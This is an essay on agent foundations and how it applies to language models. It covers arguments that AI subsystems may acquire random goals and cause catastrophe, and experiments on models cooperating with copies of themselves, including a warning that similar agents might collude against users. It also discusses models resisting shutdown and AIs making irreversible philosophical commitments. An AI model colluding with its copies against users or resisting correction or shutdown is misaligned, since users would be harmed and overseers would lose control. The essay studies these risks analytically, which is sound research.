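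AlphaGo's top level, in the program that beat the best human Go players, includes a search through possible moves, practice games against itself, and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The subsystem reasoning is whatever the network does when it suggests a move, which may include something like predicting consequences. Even Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method on which AIXI relies, has both levels. Its top level scores programs by how well they predict. Some of the best-predicting programs might contain reasoners with their own aims, and those reasoners could come to dominate the predictions.

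The distinction leads to an argument for agent foundations that differs from Dewey's version:

1. The first AIs that can change the course of the world will be good at consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their effects.
2. If AI development continues on its default path, this reasoning won't be in the top level.
3. It will therefore be in a subsystem.
4. Reasoning that arises in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal.
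5. The first such AIs will therefore have goals that conflict with human interests, and will cause a catastrophe.

MIRI hoped to escape the conclusion by discovering how good consequentialist reasoning works, so that designers could put it in the top level. Soares did not think that people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a powerful AI, and said he would be less worried if they did. He feared that they would build one without that understanding, and that it would be much harder to align as a result.

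Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped to work out the argument, was most sceptical of step 1, because an AI might have a huge effect while reasoning about consequences only within certain domains. AlphaGo, for example, predicts moves but has no concept of the physical world. He was also torn about step 4, because the selection process might push a system's goal towards something reasonable. The reply was that very different final goals can lead to the same useful behaviour, so selecting for that behaviour does little to narrow down the goal.

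Language models have largely confirmed step 2. Their developers write the network's architecture, the training objective and the method for updating the weights, and none of these is a procedure for deciding what to do. This strengthens the worry, but it also means that designers can no longer write a theorem about good decisions into the system's code. Such a theorem can matter only by describing what the network does, predicting what training will produce, or giving engineers something to test.

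Systems that run a model many times on the same task and let an evaluator pick the best line of reasoning are a partial exception. People wrote that outer search, and one participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that it would be easy to redirect, because anyone could change the prompt or swap the evaluator. Rohin Shah agreed about systems in the near future, but added that if this stayed true all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. He seriously doubted that the first AIs to transform the world would contain, inside the network, a goal that someone could find and replace. He argued that training favours whatever saves computation, and that rules of thumb take less computation than search.

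Other critics object to the word "agent" itself. A model that predicts text can imitate many characters with conflicting goals, and may have no goals of its own. On this view, a theory that assumes too much about agents might not apply to the AI systems that most affect the future. The objection is somewhat weaker now that companies sell language models as agents that carry out tasks for users, but a program can act in a loop and use tools without having the stable goals that the theory is about.

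### Whether agency has an exact theory

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, who was then sceptical of agent foundations, used the name "realism about rationality" for an assumption he saw behind the field. A realist in this sense expects reasoning and intelligence to be more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. Physicists define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can express a particular organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and environment.

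Ngo thought the assumption made several other ideas seem natural, including that an ideal decision theory exists, that advanced AI would be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are bad even for someone who never loses anything by them. He leaned against the assumption because intelligence is messy in people, in animals and in neural networks, the closest anyone had come to building a replica of it.

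Abram Demski replied that the assumption made little difference to him. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and he denied that there is "a true rationality out there in the world" (quoted in riceissa 2020, *Plausible cases for HRAD work*). He worked on the subject because he was confused about it and thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. He argued that biologists without a theory of evolution should want one, even though fitness is messy, because it would explain why different animals have so much in common.

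Shah doubted that MIRI's theories could help, because a rough theory supports only conclusions close to it. People make complicated things by stacking abstractions, which requires each one to be reliable. A programmer who writes "x + y" doesn't think about how the machine adds, and can build a search engine on thousands of such steps because each one almost never fails. Someone who knows about natural selection can infer that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but can't stack ten further inferences on that one. According to Issa Rice's wiki, Shah's case is that real advanced AIs are at least two levels above any mathematical theory of rationality, which is too far for a rough theory to support conclusions about them.

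Demski thought people could build on fitness to some extent, and mentioned kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. He also described another way to gain confidence, used in computer security. Experts there look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and don't usually need an exact model of an attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions must be about the system people build, and that a rough theory several levels away from that system can't make anyone confident in them.

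David Manheim, who later wrote the four-arguments paper with Rice, disagreed that a precise theory is one that survives many levels of abstraction. He wrote that every abstraction loses some accuracy, and that a precise theory is better because people can calculate how much they have lost. Economists know the model of perfectly rational buyers is wrong but keep using it, partly because they can begin to estimate how wrong it is. By this standard, a theory of ideal agents could be useful for language models, without anyone having to believe they are ideal agents, if it came with a measure of how far a given model departs from the ideal.

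If better reasoning is more complicated, the most capable AIs may be the hardest to describe. Matrix multiplication algorithms follow this pattern. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, while faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4, and each is more complicated than the last. A defender of exact theory replied that the complexity comes from seeking the best possible speed, and that there is a simple explanation of why the problem can be solved in a reasonable time at all.

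Shah's objection applies more strongly to some problems than to others. He exempted work that is directly about the AI in question, such as correcting the idea that people could just unplug it, because a rough theory can reach one level. In a comment on riceissa's post, Kosoy ranked the guarantees a theory might provide. The best would be a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm and a proof (or at least very solid evidence) that the algorithm meets the definition. The second best would be a practical algorithm modelled on an impractical one that has a proof, as in deep Q-learning. The weakest would be a rigorous model of every way the system could fail, with informal reasons to think that a given algorithm avoids them. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's work because each is about the system people eventually build.

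Kosoy and Shah agreed on less than this might suggest, since Kosoy also thought that several of MIRI's problems had a place in her own programme. But she thought it was too ambitious to seek a theory that predicts *any* agent. She cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has some interesting property. Theorists would have to assume something about how the agent was designed or trained.

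Ngo has since written, in a comment on Altair's post, that his position has moved "dramatically" and that he now basically endorses something very close to the realism he had criticised. He would treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. He gives little of his reasoning, so the comment is better evidence that the question is still open than that realism is correct.

### Altair's case, and the comment under it

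Altair argues that theorists can make progress without experiments on trained systems. In Altair's view, agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, just as a computation is the same whether a person does it on paper or a machine does it with transistors. Computer scientists invented general-purpose programming languages before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before there were quantum computers. Once people had the right definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking their ideas against the physical world.

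He thinks the study of agents is in a similar position, except that researchers haven't yet settled which mathematical objects to study. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. To him, being asked about his experiments is like being asked why he hasn't soldered together a prototype. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, building one to study it would be too dangerous, and existing models don't display the phenomenon. People already know the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but he thinks they don't understand what they know and that more data won't give them that understanding.

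The longest reply came from a critic whose name LessWrong no longer displays. The critic wrote that for every mathematical model that captures something real, there are a million similar-looking ones that don't, and that only experiments can tell them apart. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Computation may also be one of the few intuitive ideas that mathematicians have managed to define so neatly.

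The critic then pointed out that Altair does have two kinds of test subject: people, and AI models that anyone can easily question. The critic asked why a theory of agency that describes neither should be expected to fit the first dangerous AI. Soares himself had written that the first artificial minds would by default be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. The critic wanted a theory to show which parts of such a mind work like an agent and which don't, and thought that nobody could find this out without examining one.

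Another commenter defended armchair reasoning, arguing that it produced Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that scientists then tested the physical theories rigorously, and that Altair's account lacked this step. Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter is also beyond the reach of experiment.

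Altair answered that he had not meant to rule out all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, but after a little over three years he has no theory that makes strong claims, so there is nothing to check yet. He also told Showell that he wants a theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which seems to conflict with his statement that current models don't display the phenomenon. Both can be true if the finished theory covers weak and partial agents as well as powerful ones, but then today's models could already supply useful examples.

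The comparison with computing supports Altair's argument less than it seems to. A theorem about all computers holds whether they are made of brass or silicon, but mathematicians still have to examine a particular machine to find out whether it is a computer in the required sense. Similarly, even if agency doesn't depend on materials, that doesn't show that gradient descent produces agents. Altair's history is also shaky. He wrote that Turing developed computability theory to build better computers, but two commenters replied that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair conceded that he wasn't confident. If the commenters are right, the example shows that pure theory can turn out to be extremely useful, but not that anyone can aim it at a practical problem in advance.

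### Decision theory in language models

Newcomb's problem is the standard test case for decision theories. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

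Similar situations may be rare for people but ordinary for AIs, because many copies of one model can face the same choice. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues put Newcomb-like questions to language models in work that first appeared in 2024, and were the first to find that more capable models tend to favour evidential theory. The AI company Anthropic found the same correlation in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

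Opus 4.7's individual answers make the pattern harder to interpret. Excluding 16 questions that measured attitudes poorly, the model did not fully agree with the evidential answer on 17. On 13 of these, the main rivals of causal theory all recommend the same thing, so the model can't have been following a more sophisticated rival. Only two of the 17 depended on whether an agent should revise its plans after learning new facts, which evidential theorists really do dispute. One of the 16 excluded questions was whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code would produce an agent that follows causal theory. The model answered no every time, which counted as a causal answer, although someone who rejects causal theory could easily say the same.

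The correlation has several possible explanations, and a higher score is consistent with all of them. Better reasoners may see that the evidential arguments are stronger. Models may also have absorbed the opinions of people who write about decision theory online, or learned them from the outputs of other models. Developers may have trained models in groups, where copies that cooperate earn more reward. The last would be pressure in the sense defined above, whereas imitation would only reflect the training text.

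Kundu and colleagues studied choices rather than opinions by having nine language models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When it did, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

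The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every stated level of similarity, including 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven out of ten answers, then less often as similarity rose, and it always defected at 100%.

The researchers also used another model to search the players' written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff was important in every condition, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Arguments of the form "a similar player will choose as I do" became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. So most of the cooperation came from models that expected to gain from it.

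Kundu and colleagues turned this pattern into a formal theory. Suppose all players follow the same strategy, and one of them considers switching. Let b be the chance that a similar player would switch in the same way. The strategy is stable if no player expects to gain by switching, given b. If b is zero, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, where each player assumes that the others won't switch, and if b is one, the players act as exact copies.

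Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A cooperator considering defection expects 1 with probability b and 3 with probability 1 − b, an average of 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 when b is above one half. A defector considering cooperation expects 2b, which is more than 1 under the same condition. Only cooperation is therefore stable when b is above one half.

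The theory fits two-player games fairly well, and the fit improved when the models did more reasoning. It fits larger groups less well. In the researchers' public goods game, several players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. The same threshold of one half should be enough for cooperation in this game, but the models had much more difficulty cooperating.

The models also did not respond to similarity only as evidence. In another experiment, the researchers told them that the similarity score came from one of ten sources, including answers to moral dilemmas, personality tests, and random coin tosses. Coin tosses are no evidence of how the other player will decide, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, of the five models tested, treated them as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the coin-toss score reached 100%. An evidential reasoner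 would ignore such a score, so in these cases the models seem to have responded to the word "similarity".

This is fairly strong evidence that decision theory describes at least some models, since their choices and stated reasons follow a distinction that philosophers drew decades before language models existed. The evidence that training pushes systems towards a particular decision theory is weaker, because the models differ so much. If training pushed them all towards the same one, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro would probably not be at opposite ends of the scale. All nine models were also answering questions about an artificial game with nothing at stake.

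Relevance in the sense of use is the easiest to establish. Companies can already measure how a model treats copies of itself, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their users. A company that wants its agents to cooperate with customers' agents, but not to collude with copies of themselves, needs to know which arguments change their behavior. Theorists have also used Newcomb-like problems to design learning methods. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes Newcomb's problem among its examples and argues that causal and evidential agents both misread the causal structure of the situation. Infra-Bayesian agents plan for a set of possible probability distributions rather than relying on a single one.

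None of these results shows which decision theory is right. Kundu and colleagues say the same of their own equilibrium, which assumes some evidential reasoning that a causal theorist would reject. The philosophical problem is still open, and whether people can leave it to later AIs depends on timing. But after these experiments, sceptics can no longer plausibly claim that the subject concerns only imaginary agents.

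### Whether models' preferences are coherent

Much of the older theory describes an agent with a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models behave as if they had one. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, and found that a single scale accounted for many of the choices and fit those of larger models better.

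Random choice gives a baseline for judging such a result. Three outcomes form three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice. Two of these are circular, so tossing a coin for each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time. A model that produces far fewer circles has some structure in its answers, but it might have learned that structure from people, who mostly agree that a cured disease is better than a lost umbrella. If larger models produce fewer circles, the cause could be better imitation or a pressure towards coherence, as with decision theory. These two explanations lead to different predictions about systems more capable than any person.

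Saying that a system has a utility function is also a weak claim unless we limit what the function may refer to, because any behaviour maximises some function, such as one that gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the system did and 0 for everything else. The interesting claim is that a simple scale fitted to one set of choices predicts what the system does in quite different situations. Answers to questions about paired outcomes can't establish that by themselves. The critic who commented on Altair's post had earlier asked what coherence arguments prove about how agents behave, and doubted that theorists could answer without new data.

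Kundu and colleagues also found some contrary evidence. Certain models cooperated significantly less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. "80% similar" and "20% different" ought to lead to the same choice, and a scale of values can't explain why they don't. Claude Haiku 4.5's strange pattern of cooperation disappeared when the researchers named a source for the score, and the model then cooperated more as the score rose.

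These may be faults of small models that training will gradually remove. The theory of coherent agents would then be relevant because training pushes models towards coherence, and today's exceptions would matter little. Ngo thought in 2018 that a much more intelligent agent might still be a loose collection of parts, as people are, and that describing its beliefs and goals would still leave out a great deal. Researchers could help decide between these views by repeating the same framing tests on successive generations of models. If the effects shrink even where inconsistency doesn't reduce a model's reward in training, there is some more general push towards coherence. If they shrink only where it does, theorists should expect powerful AIs to be coherent in some areas and erratic in others.

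### The other problems

The similarity experiments are relevant to **Vingean reflection** because an AI that can't predict its successor in detail might trust it for seeming to reason in the same way. Kundu and colleagues showed models another model's answers and explanations, then asked them to rate how similar that model was to themselves. They compared these ratings with how often the two models gave the same responses. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models often disagreed but still rated each other as highly similar. The ratings also depended more on which model was judging than on which one it judged.

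These mistakes affected how the models played. With mutual defection worth 1 and mutual cooperation worth 2, models that received the real rate of agreement on the exam earned 1.02 on average, so they almost always defected. Models that received the ratings earned 1.62. When the researchers showed the judges the answers without the explanations, the ratings fell, so a familiar style of explanation had apparently raised them. These models trusted too much, and a theory of when resemblance justifies trust would be useful, although the Löbian obstacle concerns the opposite problem of agents that trust too little.

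**Ontology identification** is relevant to trained systems almost by definition, since a trained network represents the world in its own way. To tell whether a network is being deceptive, engineers need to know what deception would look like inside it. Activity that represents deception might only mean that the model is representing someone else's deception. Work on natural latents assumes that different minds settle on the same concepts, but this is an open question. One sceptic pointed out that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, although people had the same kind of brain then as now. Concepts that seem natural in hindsight may take a mind a very long time to find, and a network could be using some that people haven't found yet.

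**Logical uncertainty** has relevance as description in a broad sense because, as Soares pointed out, any realistic reasoner faces it. AlphaGo's search already handles part of the problem without a theory, by estimating which moves are good instead of computing the whole game. That counts against relevance as use. If engineers can keep handling it this way, they may need the theory only for Soares's original purpose, telling what a system is aiming at.

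The relevance of **corrigibility** depends least on whether networks resemble ideal agents. Developers can test for both failures described in the shutdown problem, resisting shutdown and trying to cause it, regardless of how a model works internally. But a model can pass because it has no stable goals to protect, then fail once further training gives it some, so the theory is most relevant to systems that training has already made somewhat agentic.

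The relevance of **metaphilosophy** is the hardest to judge. Language models already produce many philosophical arguments that researchers could study, but there is still no agreed standard for evaluating them. Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the word refers to anything coherent, and suspects that people's ways of doing philosophy may just be products of their instincts and surroundings. If he is right, there is no correct method for a model to learn, but developers would still be choosing a method whenever they rewarded a model for a philosophical argument that their raters found convincing.

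## Timing: before or after superhuman reflective agents

People will need answers to some agent-foundations questions much sooner than others. Companies can already test whether a model resists shutdown, but none yet has to decide how an AI should bargain with a civilisation it will never meet.

The main dividing line is the point when AI systems take over from people most of the research on how to train the next model. A reflective agent examines its own goals and reasoning and can change them, in itself or in its successors. Today's models have little opportunity to do this, because people decide how to train the next model. After that point, AI systems will in effect choose the goals and habits of reasoning that later systems inherit.

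Some problems affect current systems. Corrigibility is the clearest case, and how models treat copies of themselves is another. Other problems do little harm now but need a solution by the handover to superhuman reflective agents. One is Vingean reflection, or how an agent can reason about successors smarter than itself, which matters little until AIs design their successors. A third class matters only after the handover, such as what a superintelligence should believe about regions of the universe it can't observe. A problem can belong to more than one class. For example, a rough test for resistance to shutdown may be enough for today's models, but developers would want a much better understanding of corrigibility before they let AIs train other AIs.

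Working through these classes in order would be a mistake, because a problem may cause harm long after the last date on which work on it could help. Let D be the last date on which the harm can be prevented. If people need L years to find and deploy a solution, they must start by D − L. Suppose an AI strikes a disastrous bargain in 2045 because of a principle that its predecessors irrevocably adopted in 2030. D is then 2030, so if people need six years to find and deploy a better principle, they must start by 2024.

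Deferring a problem to AI researchers assumes that they will solve it faster than people would. If trustworthy AI researchers arrive in year A and need M years, they finish in time as long as A + M is no later than the deadline, D. Researchers who arrived in early 2029 and needed six months would easily meet a 2030 deadline. But they might already have a bad principle that the research was meant to correct when they take over. The problem would then have to be solved by the time they arrive, so D would equal A and they would miss the deadline however fast they worked. Much of the disagreement about timing in agent foundations is about which problems have to be solved that early.

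### Tests for what can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that problems other than alignment are also worth preparing for. Many people who expect superintelligence disagree, because they think that nothing else matters if alignment fails and that aligned AIs can deal with everything else if it succeeds. The paper agrees with them that some work should wait. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, someone who searches for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until that AI arrives.

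Most theorems about logical uncertainty seem like work that can wait for later AI systems. AI systems have already proved theorems that mathematicians had not, and people can check the proofs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in subjects that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, including mathematics and computer science. A later system might need only an afternoon to prove a theorem that would take a person two years.

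MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several conditions under which waiting is unwise. They have in mind challenges such as new weapons and claims to resources in space, but the conditions also apply to theory.

Some challenges arise before any AI that could help with them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and more powerful AI would come too late to undo this because the same group would control it. The same applies to corrigibility, since an agent that resists correction can also prevent people from building or using the AI that would have solved the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse are also asking what people can leave to *aligned* superintelligence, so people can't defer the problems they must solve to align it.

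In other cases the challenge comes late but the opportunity to prepare for it ends early. One reason is that early decisions set precedents. The last significant international agreement on outer space has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that model specifications, the documents in which companies describe how their AIs should behave, could set norms that carry over to superintelligent advisers. This matters for **decision theory**, because a company that trains its models to cooperate with their own copies, or not to, sets a precedent even if it has no theory. Still, a company can retrain a model far more easily than governments can renegotiate a treaty. The precedent becomes hard to reverse mainly when models start to train their successors.

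Time lags are another reason to start early. Institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and people take years to learn a subject. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if people are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend on their existing knowledge and beliefs, which may not change fast enough. For **Vingean reflection**, somebody will have to approve the first successor that an AI has largely designed. If that person has only just encountered the question of when to trust a smarter agent, even a correct theory from an AI might not help much. This is a reason to train people in the subject now, and the training might help even if nobody has solved the problem by then.

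Finally, some agreements are possible only behind a veil of ignorance, while nobody knows who will end up with power. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. For example, if a share s is worth √s, the guarantee is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 and the gamble 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Once one side has won, it can keep everything for certain, so it has no reason to share.

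**Metaphilosophy** offers a similar opportunity. People with different moral views might now agree on a fair procedure for deciding what AIs should value. If powerful AIs later began to favour one of those views, its supporters would have less reason to compromise. *Reminder*, a LessWrong post about how much of ethics is unsolved, presents the idea as a game in which the player must choose a moral framework for the whole world to follow from tomorrow, when everyone will also swap lives with a random person. But a veil of ignorance hides less in philosophy than in politics, because a committed utilitarian who doesn't know whether she will have power still knows which theory she wants the AIs to adopt. Acting early could also produce only an agreement about procedure, which is much less than a solution to metaphilosophy.

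MacAskill and Moorhouse also give reasons to work early even on a problem that AI will eventually solve. Gathering data or writing well-defined questions can make AI useful sooner, and a few months could matter a great deal during very fast progress. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* similarly criticizes the plan to build an AI as good as a top researcher and tell it to "solve alignment". Such an AI would be difficult to trust, and the request is too vague.

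In **ontology identification**, "find our concepts inside this network" is not yet a question that an AI could answer and a person could check, because nobody has stated what would count as finding a concept. A mathematician who supplied that definition would give AI researchers a problem they could start on immediately. For problems like this, deconfusion is more urgent than proof, because later systems can probably produce the proofs but may answer the wrong question if people haven't worked out what they are asking.

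### DiGiovanni's argument about wisdom concepts

The tests above mostly concern events such as takeovers, treaties and races. Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies how very advanced AIs might interact with each other, argued in 2025 that some philosophical questions also need work before the handover, even if no decision depends on them until long afterward.

He assumes that alignment has gone well and that highly capable AIs are trying to do what people want. They may still face strange choices that nobody can reverse. His main example is acausal trade, in which two agents that can't communicate or affect each other each do something the other values, because each has worked out how the other reasons. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

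1. Some concepts affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake. Whether a trade was a disaster depends partly on what it was reasonable for the AI to believe, and on what makes a decision a good one.
2. For some of these concepts, nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another. DiGiovanni calls a concept that meets both conditions a wisdom concept.
3. An AI may be harmless, and excellent at everything people can check, without sharing the views that people would endorse after reflection on questions they can't check.
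4. The first AIs to which people defer will start with some attitude to these concepts, and that attitude will shape their successors' decisions.
5. If people leave all the thinking about wisdom concepts to AIs, the result could therefore be "garbage in, garbage out".

DiGiovanni grants that an AI with the right intentions may have the right attitudes by definition, but people can't observe alignment in that sense. They would infer it from the AI's behaviour, and the fact that an AI hasn't disempowered anyone is little evidence of its views on rational belief.

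He illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue between two copies of an aligned AI. One copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that certain distant superintelligences, which love creating pointy shapes, make decisions similarly to it. The other asks why it trusts the methods that produced this number. The first answers that they have worked well in many situations, and the second objects that such principles define what counts as working. They consider asking more copies of themselves to reflect, but they are already the copies that people asked. Then they decide to idealise the views their developers held in 2030, but find that they don't know what "idealise" means.

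A mistake can also become permanent by accident. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would have wanted, and defines that version as one with its present principles for assigning prior probabilities. If it later stops believing that rational thought has to start from prior probabilities, the commitment will still bind it to the old view.

**Decision theory** is one of DiGiovanni's wisdom concepts. An agent's attitude to acausal trade depends on whether it accepts causal, evidential or some other decision theory, but DiGiovanni adds that even agents with the same theory may disagree about what to do. In a large enough universe, an evidential reasoner may treat its own cooperation as evidence that many similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. But "deciding to cooperate" could mean performing one cooperative act or committing to cooperate with everyone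 who makes the same commitment. The strength of the evidence, and so of the reason to cooperate, depends on which is meant.

A real agent also has no sharp boundary between considering an action and forming the intention to do it. This is a problem for an evidential reasoner, which can't work out what an action is evidence for until someone specifies what counts as the action. DiGiovanni also thinks that the choice between the main theories may depend on deeper principles that nobody has discovered. If so, an AI that adopted the best theory of 2026 and made irrevocable commitments based on it could be making a serious mistake.

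**Anthropics** is the study of what someone should conclude from the fact that they exist and are observing what they observe. Nick Bostrom has argued that scientists can't ignore it, because in a large enough universe somebody will see every possible instrument reading, so the bare fact that a reading occurred would be no evidence for anything. Scientists have to reason about the chance that *they* would see it. But the theories of how to do this all have strange consequences, and DiGiovanni doesn't think any of them is clearly best. The choice of theory could affect which distant agents an AI tries to cooperate with.

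The Sleeping Beauty problem illustrates his second condition. Experimenters put a volunteer to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer one half, because she knew the coin was fair and has learned nothing new. Others answer one third, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings follow heads.

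Repeating the Sleeping Beauty experiment doesn't settle how confident she should be in heads. Let p be that confidence, and penalise her by the square of her error. The average penalty per waking is (1/3)(1 − p)² + (2/3)p², which is lowest when p = 1/3. If each experiment counts only once, however many times she wakes, the average is (1/2)(1 − p)² + (1/2)p², which is lowest when p = 1/2. People who answer 1/3 and people who answer 1/2 agree on all the frequencies. An AI trained on either score would learn the answer its trainers built in by choosing that score.

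**Logical non-omniscience** is DiGiovanni's name for the condition behind logical uncertainty. The problem looked easy to defer when the question was who should prove the theorems, but DiGiovanni asks what standards a limited reasoner should meet. Even if an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power must assign an exact probability to every hypothesis, it is not obvious why a reasoner without that power should too. He argues that a limited agent may need a different standard, though people often treat this as a practical matter of approximating the ideal.

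This could undermine a common hope about acausal trade, that all mature superintelligences will adopt the same decision theory and so coordinate. Limited agents might agree on the theory and still follow different procedures, since each has to decide how long to think and what to leave out. Counterfactuals are again a problem too. In one proposal for avoiding conflict, two agents agree to bargain as they would have without the agreement, but to skip any fighting. Each has to know what the other *would have* done. If Alice can't read Bob's program, she must guess from the evidence she has, and he may interpret the same evidence differently.

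DiGiovanni leaves open how much deconfusion people should do before the handover, and of what kind, and says that thinking about some concepts at a high level might be enough. For example, people who recognised only that anthropics was unsettled could train AIs not to make irreversible commitments that depend on it. So his argument gives a good reason to start, but on its own it can't show that the tenth researcher on anthropics would do more good than the tenth on corrigibility.

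### Whether AIs will be good philosophers anyway

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and DiGiovanni calls it an open question how far good behaviour and checkable skill generalise. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* He argues that evolution selected people for reproduction, not for true beliefs about metaphysics, but people developed a general ability to reason and learned some philosophy with it. He thinks they know, for example, that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with a false appearance of age, which no experiment could verify. Developers who aim for philosophical skill might do better than evolution. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

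Bentham's Bulldog proposes, among other things, that human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the AIs, which would then grade the next generation. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But he concedes that a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the grades would not favour either view. Fin Moorhouse doubted in a Forethought podcast that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

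Carl Shulman has suggested another approach. Developers would train several superintelligences to follow different rules of reasoning, such as giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would find out which system did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask that system the philosophical questions. The first AI in DiGiovanni's dialogue makes a very similar argument in its own defence, and the second AI's objection applies here too. Two systems could have identical records in physics and forecasting while one answered a half and the other a third in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The method would still be somewhat useful, because it would eliminate careless reasoners.

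A little evidence from existing models fits DiGiovanni's worry. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who now works on AI safety, has found language models bad at formal philosophy, including parts that look mathematical, such as inventing proofs and finding counterexamples. He had expected more of their skill in mathematics to carry over. He suggests this is because developers can't easily reward correct philosophy in training, and because the text models learn from contains far more bad philosophical reasoning than bad mathematics. This is one person's experience with models that companies frequently replace.

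*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* gives a further reason for doubt. Alignment researchers seem to need a correct understanding of what values are. Nobody has one, so it is reasonable to remain uncertain for now. But developers have to choose a training target, and could easily produce an AI more confident about the nature of values than any careful philosopher would be.

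Bentham's Bulldog says he doesn't know when AIs would become this good. In the notation above, even if he is right that A exists, deferral also requires A to come early enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on alignment, proposes an explicit order of events in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He would first automate the more checkable kinds of alignment research, then use a huge amount of that work to help automate conceptual research safely. The plan would help with philosophy only if no AI made an irreversible philosophical choice during the first stage.

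### Postponing philosophy with a corrigible AI

DiGiovanni's argument is about AIs that act on their own philosophical views. If an AI were corrigible, leaving the conclusions to people and letting them correct it, people might be able to build it first and do the philosophy later. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* raised this point and asked him for the strongest examples of problems that people couldn't put off this way.

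Thornley holds a similar view. He agrees that the philosophical questions are very important but thinks they are extremely hard to answer now. He expects aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views it wants to act on. Such an assistant could set out every position on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend entire careers on a small part of this work, and they make mistakes. Max Harms, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, goes further and argues that the only safe design is an AI that has no values of its own and defers entirely to its human operators.

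Dai answered the commenter with a link to the discussion under *Reminder*. In a draft he posted there, he observes that alignment researchers tend to imagine an AI that serves someone like themselves, who knows their values might be mistaken and wants to think carefully about them. An AI could help that person simply by keeping them safe and giving them time and resources. But many people have no interest in philosophy, and ordinary conversation can change their values in extreme ways. Dai argues that giving them godlike powers could be as catastrophic as a takeover by misaligned AI, because either way more or less random values would determine the future.

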